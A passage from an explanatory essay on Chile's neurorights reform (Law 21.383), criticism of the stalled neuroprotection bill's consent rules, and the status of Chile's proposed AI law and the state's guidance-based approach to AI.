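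Belisario and colleagues doubt that the brain is a good starting point. They cite Pablo López Silva, who objects that people, not organs, have emotions and freedom. Rights likewise belong to the whole person. This is a strong objection to Girardi's "brain inviolability" but a weaker one to the adopted text, which protects people's integrity and, as part of that, singles out brain activity for special care. The government's general principle also applies to every technology. The compromise dropped Yuste's five rights, but in one respect it is closer to his wider ambition than the senators' original draft was.

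### The bills that were meant to follow

Law 21.383 leaves the details to legislation, and the neuroprotection bill was supposed to supply many of them. Yuste favoured what he called a medical model, under which Chile would apply its health code to all neurotechnology, including devices that need no surgery and that people can buy in a shop, as they would a mobile phone. Makers would have to meet medical standards, and a "technocratic oath", based on the Hippocratic oath, would commit engineers and companies to the same ethics as doctors.

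Medical researchers thought the bill could endanger patients. According to Belisario and colleagues, Ruiz and others objected that it would prohibit brain-computer interfaces for patients who can't give consent. For someone unable to speak or move, such an interface may be the only way to communicate. The bill's definition of neurotechnology is also so broad that it could cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and nervous system monitoring during surgery. After a stroke or a serious head injury, doctors often have no time to wait until the patient can consent.

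Belisario and colleagues also argue that Chile's 2012 law on patients' rights already showed how excessive restrictions can harm research and medical practice. They cite Danielle Zaror, a researcher on law and technology at the Universidad de Chile, in support.

These are the critics' most practical objections, and they are persuasive about the bill as drafted. They aren't reasons to reject all regulation of neurotechnology, because Congress could add exceptions for emergencies and let a representative consent. Girardi's own amendment to the constitutional reform included consent by a representative. A narrower bill could focus on consumer devices and leave established treatments to existing medical law.

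In their 2026 article, accepted in July 2025, Belisario and colleagues describe the neuroprotection bill as pending and unlikely to revive. The president had not renewed its "urgency", the procedure by which a Chilean government presses Congress to deal with a bill quickly.

The AI bill is a separate initiative that President Boric's government introduced in May 2024 (*Proyecto de ley que regula la inteligencia artificial en Chile*, 2024, a Universidad de Chile thesis). Congress merged it with an earlier bill, and the combined proposal was still under discussion in December 2025, when Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) published a critical analysis of its design in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*. Libertad y Desarrollo (2025), a free-market think tank, had objected that the bill resembled European regulation and could slow the development and use of AI in Chile. It contrasted the bill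 with self-regulation in the United States.

In the meantime, Chile has taken a gradual, sector-by-sector approach to AI in the state, relying more on official circulars, codes of ethics and recommendations than on systematic legislation, according to *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno* (Guerra, 2026), an April paper from the congressional library. These are quicker to revise than a statute, but they usually give citizens less to rely on in court.

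Some scholars have worked on both neurorights and AI, but Millaleo has no comparable record on either subject. Carlos Amunátegui, who co-wrote the critical analysis of the AI bill, was a guest of the Senate committee on the brain reform and later examined the reform's first effects in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos* (2025). Zaror spoke about AI regulation at a regional webinar on 15 July 2026. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) uses that webinar in its comparison of Peru and Chile.
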